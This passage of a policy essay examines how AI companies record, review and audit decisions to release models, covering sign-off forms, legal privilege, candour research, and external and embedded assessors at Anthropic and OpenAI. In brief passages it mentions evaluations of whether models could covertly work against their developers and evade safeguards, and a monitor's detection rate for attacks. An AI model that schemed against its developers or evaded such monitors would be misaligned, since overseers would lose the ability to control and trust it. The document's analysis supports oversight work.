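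No rule can stop people from making the real decision in an unrecorded conversation. Thiokol's managers conferred off the line, and a chief executive could settle a release in a corridor and have someone fill in the required form afterwards. But a company can make the form a condition of release, with software that blocks a model from public servers until the person with authority has approved that version. Someone then has to take responsibility for the decision before it has any effect. Like Kilminster, that person might be signing for a choice that several people made under pressure, but the investigator at least knows whom to question first.

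Others object that a form with twelve signatures leaves nobody responsible, since each person can assume that the other eleven have checked. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 1968 study by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. An approver has a defined job and more time than a bystander, so the effect may be much weaker among people signing a release form.

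One remedy is to have a single person sign for the decision and everyone else sign for a specific statement. An engineer would sign the statement "the monitor caught 70 per cent of test attacks in Portuguese", and only the chief executive would sign the approval. British banks have worked under a similar principle since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most firms reported a positive effect on behaviour, though the Authority supervises these firms, which may have influenced their answers.

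### Candour and the fear of lawsuits

The most serious objection to required records is probably that a company could comply by filing statements that mean very little. Lawyers often advise staff to write as if a hostile lawyer will read every word, which could encourage such statements.

Google's antitrust cases show how far a company can go to avoid leaving written records. Google's internal chat tool deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google left that choice to individual employees even when it had a legal duty to preserve evidence for a case about its app store. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chat evidence out of litigation. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the case about Google's search business, wrote that he was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid a paper trail. Google had trained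 staff to avoid certain words and to add lawyers to their emails. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard a case about Google's advertising technology, criticised the company's misuse of legal privilege.

The cases support the objection, since fear of litigation clearly changed how people at Google communicated. But the missing messages also hurt Google in the app store case, where Donato told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to the company, and Google lost. Mehta imposed no penalty, however, so the deterrent is uncertain. Courts can also punish a company only for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep. A duty to write down reasons would fill the gap this leaves when an executive never records hers.

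AI companies' own documents now expose them to more legal risk. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and criticised an internal culture that he said put growth ahead of safety. Internal messages are natural evidence for a claim about culture, so OpenAI's staff now have a strong reason to choose their words carefully. But the company also has a reason to keep good records, because a dated note showing that an executive read a warning and responded sensibly would help its defence.

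Legal privilege creates a narrower problem. American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer on an email about launch dates doesn't turn it into legal advice. In practice, though, a company can withhold the email and leave the other side to challenge the claim of privilege. The best answer is to keep the lawyers' memo, which can stay secret, separate from a short decision record that gives the evidence, the advice, the decision and the reasons without legal analysis.

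The best evidence on candour comes from the US Federal Reserve. Until 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes, but staff had kept transcripts. When this came out, the committee agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare how members spoke before and after they learned that others would read their words.

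Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement after the Fed decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of their meetings. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse the language in the same meetings. They also found more conformity, but less experienced members prepared better and brought more data. Judging by a measure of how much members influenced the discussion, the benefit of better preparation appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity.

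Members learned in 1993 both that a full record existed and that the public would read it, so the studies can't separate the two effects. Publication probably discouraged dissent more than the record itself did, since few people mind disagreeing with the chair in a document that only a handful of colleagues will see. An AI company could therefore keep the full record confidential, give it to an independent reader, and publish a summary. A five-year delay in publication would be too long to help anyone correct a mistake, because most AI models would be obsolete by then.

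### Whether giving reasons improves the choice

In an experiment that Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence from a murder case in one of two orders and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. People who never had to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, and so did people who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it. People who knew before reading did not make this mistake.

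Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this and many other experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that accountability helps only under fairly demanding conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be interested in how people decide rather than in a specific outcome, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason to ask. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for arguments to defend their choice. In some experiments accountability made judgement worse, for instance because people gave weight to irrelevant details.

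Decisions about AI models meet some of these conditions poorly. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) write for the leaders who appointed them, and can probably guess what those leaders want in the week before a launch. A chief executive who has announced a release date has already made a commitment. The board committee is a better audience in theory, since it has experts and a right to ask, but it doesn't have to ask about every release. But most of the experiments involved students who spent about an hour on questions that did not affect them, so the results, both good and bad, do not transfer directly to executives.

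Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those who had to answer for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

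AI companies rarely learn whether a judgement about catastrophe was accurate, because a model that causes no disaster may still have been dangerous. But the reasons for a release often include smaller predictions that the company can check within weeks. In the clinic case, the chief executive relied on predictions that a new monitor would be in place by the end of April and that the company would have few Portuguese-speaking customers before the summer. If the company had checked these predictions, it would have discovered in May, four months before the attack, that the monitor was missing.

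Executives sometimes decide first and write their reasons later. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, explained in writing that he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The internal record showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected his explanation as contrived.

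Ross's memo would have misled anyone who read it alone. The emails and drafts behind it let the court compare the stated reason with the order of events. An AI company that keeps only its final statement of reasons would have the equivalent of Ross's memo. It should also keep the dated advice and any earlier drafts, and it could ask whoever makes the decision for provisional reasons before anyone sets a launch date. American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time and do not accept better ones that its lawyers think of later. A company's board could apply the same rule to its chief executive's decisions.

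Making paperwork compulsory may also remove much of its value. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, Alex Haynes and colleagues found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when teams began to use a safety checklist. When Ontario required checklists, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. The Canadian death rate was already lower, which left less room for improvement, but some teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. An AI executive could likewise tick "residual risk acceptable" on a form without discussing the risk, but would find it harder to answer a question such as "what would change your mind?" without thinking.

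### When there is no time to write

Writing a record should not delay an urgent response, such as switching off an AI model that is helping criminals attack a hospital. OpenAI has a fast track for such cases, under which the chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should coordinate with the company's leadership on an immediate response.

People can act urgently and still keep a record at the time. A US federal judge, for example, can approve a search warrant by telephone but must have any testimony beyond the written application recorded word for word. An AI company could record an emergency call with everyone's knowledge, or ask one participant to send a three-sentence message when it ends. A fuller account could follow within a few days.

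The objection is much weaker for releases than for shutdowns. A company that launches a model a day late usually loses only a day's sales. Some releases are urgent, for instance when defenders need a cyber model to find a flaw that attackers are already using. Even then, the company should be able to produce a signed paragraph, since it will have spent weeks testing the model. A framework could reasonably let staff restrict or withdraw a model before writing the record, but require the record before they expand access.

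### Employees as readers

Anthropic and OpenAI both give staff some access to the evidence behind the companies' decisions. Staff understand the work, so an engineer might notice that a report had left out a failed test when an outsider would not.

Anthropic's rules require at least 200 employees to receive the unredacted Risk Report, which makes it fairly risky to quietly omit something from the public version. Anthropic relies on these employees to raise concerns if the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose among recipients. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must document each report and what the company found, and update the board every quarter. It promises to protect people who report from retaliation,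 and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

OpenAI employees have to request the summary of the tests and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG)'s recommendation. If the summary showed that the SAG wanted stronger safeguards, and OpenAI then released the model without them, an employee who had read it would know that the leadership had overruled its advisers. However, OpenAI doesn't promise to include the leadership's reasons. Requesting the summary could also reveal who is asking questions, which wouldn't happen if an employee opened a report that 200 colleagues had also received.

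Employees who read the file are better placed to notice a problem than to make the company fix it. They are not independent, however many of them read it, because they depend on the company for their salaries and often own some of its shares. Confidentiality agreements also limit what they can tell anyone else.

### External reviews and compliance reviews

An organisation that externally reviews Anthropic's Risk Report cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved cannot have close personal relationships with its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights, and they comment publicly on whether the more extensive redactions in the public version were reasonable.

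Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases, and that review may be private. Anthropic has done more than the policy requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of its Risk Reports over the past year. The policy promises reviewers the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but not the internal feedback that the board receives, where they would be most likely to find dissent.

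A compliance review is a more natural occasion for reading decision records, because the reviewer checks whether the company kept each promise in its safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues argue that such reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and can reassure people inside and outside the company. They also discuss the costs and the risks of leaks and reputational harm, and set out options for who should conduct the review and how much to disclose.

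Anthropic limits its roughly annual compliance review to procedure, so the reviewer might confirm that the chief executive and the RSO both approved a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have. That confirmation is still useful, and it depends almost entirely on records, because an unrecorded approval is very hard to verify.

No third-party review of Anthropic's compliance with its policy appears to be public, and Anthropic's page of policy updates listed none as of 26 May 2026. The policy does not commit the company to publishing these reviews, so it may have commissioned one and kept it private. The closest public document is Anthropic's account of its own compliance in October 2024. Besides the late tests mentioned earlier, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks in a test of model autonomy, although on one reading its policy had to be amended first. The company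 concluded that it needed to track compliance better. It deserves some credit for publishing this account, but readers have to trust that it found every problem.

If a company chooses which approvals to show a reviewer, it could leave out a release that nobody signed for. The reviewer can reduce that problem by picking releases from the server logs and asking for the approval of each. Audits under the Illinois law could use the same method from 2028.

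### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, with company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

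Because of the exception for privileged material, METR might never see the chief executive's explanation for a release if it was in an email seeking legal advice from the company's lawyer. A separate decision record would solve this, unless Anthropic treated it as privileged too.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR may describe the redactions and say whether they were justified. Infobae describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

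In its earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed, as far as possible, which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He added that the project was separate from the new embedded programme. His argument is reasonable for details of how to train a model, but it would be a much weaker reason to redact who approved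 a release or whether an adviser objected, because competitors could not use that information to build anything.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase. The table is based on the account on the blog thezvi.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may publish |
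|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; perhaps later its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
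| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, but not results about models used only internally |

All four subjects concern the models and the tests, not how OpenAI decides to release a model, and thezvi points out that nobody has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A second project, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to conduct in early 2027, comes closest because it would include information on how test results inform release decisions. In the first phase, an assessor might find a serious flaw in a model without learning whether the person who approved the model knew about it.

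Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows why written records matter even to someone who can talk to staff. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, but Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that the SAG had advised against using a certain model internally. Apollo could establish this itself if it could read the SAG's dated recommendation, but would probably need OpenAI's confirmation if the advice had never been written down. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact the document as confidential, though not simply because the finding was unfavourable.

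Under the pilot described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the pilot. The right is valuable because readers who know that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements will treat the report more cautiously, though they may not learn what the statements were.

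The assessors also have few ways to learn that a document exists. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If the main argument about a release took place on Slack, the assessors would see only what someone later copied into a report.

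Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticises OpenAI's power, in many cases, to approve individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI answered some of the criticism in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. This arrangement is better than inviting evaluators in for a few days after an accident, but assessors still see far less than an employee can.

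Staff may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face breach. thezvi says the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and warns of a chilling effect whether or not the dismissals were justified. Anyone who now wants to tell an assessor about an ignored warning has to consider whether that would count as inappropriate sharing. Showing the assessor a document that OpenAI has already agreed to share would be much safer.

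Even with access to everything, a small team could not read it all. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With a one-page decision record and references to the test results and advice, such a team would have known where to begin, although it would still have had to check the record's accuracy against the logs.

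Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published almost seven weeks before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. An assessor who finds that a warning was ignored can publish that finding, if the agreement allows it, but can't stop the release. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, so the finding will be most useful if it reaches the board while the model can still be withdrawn.
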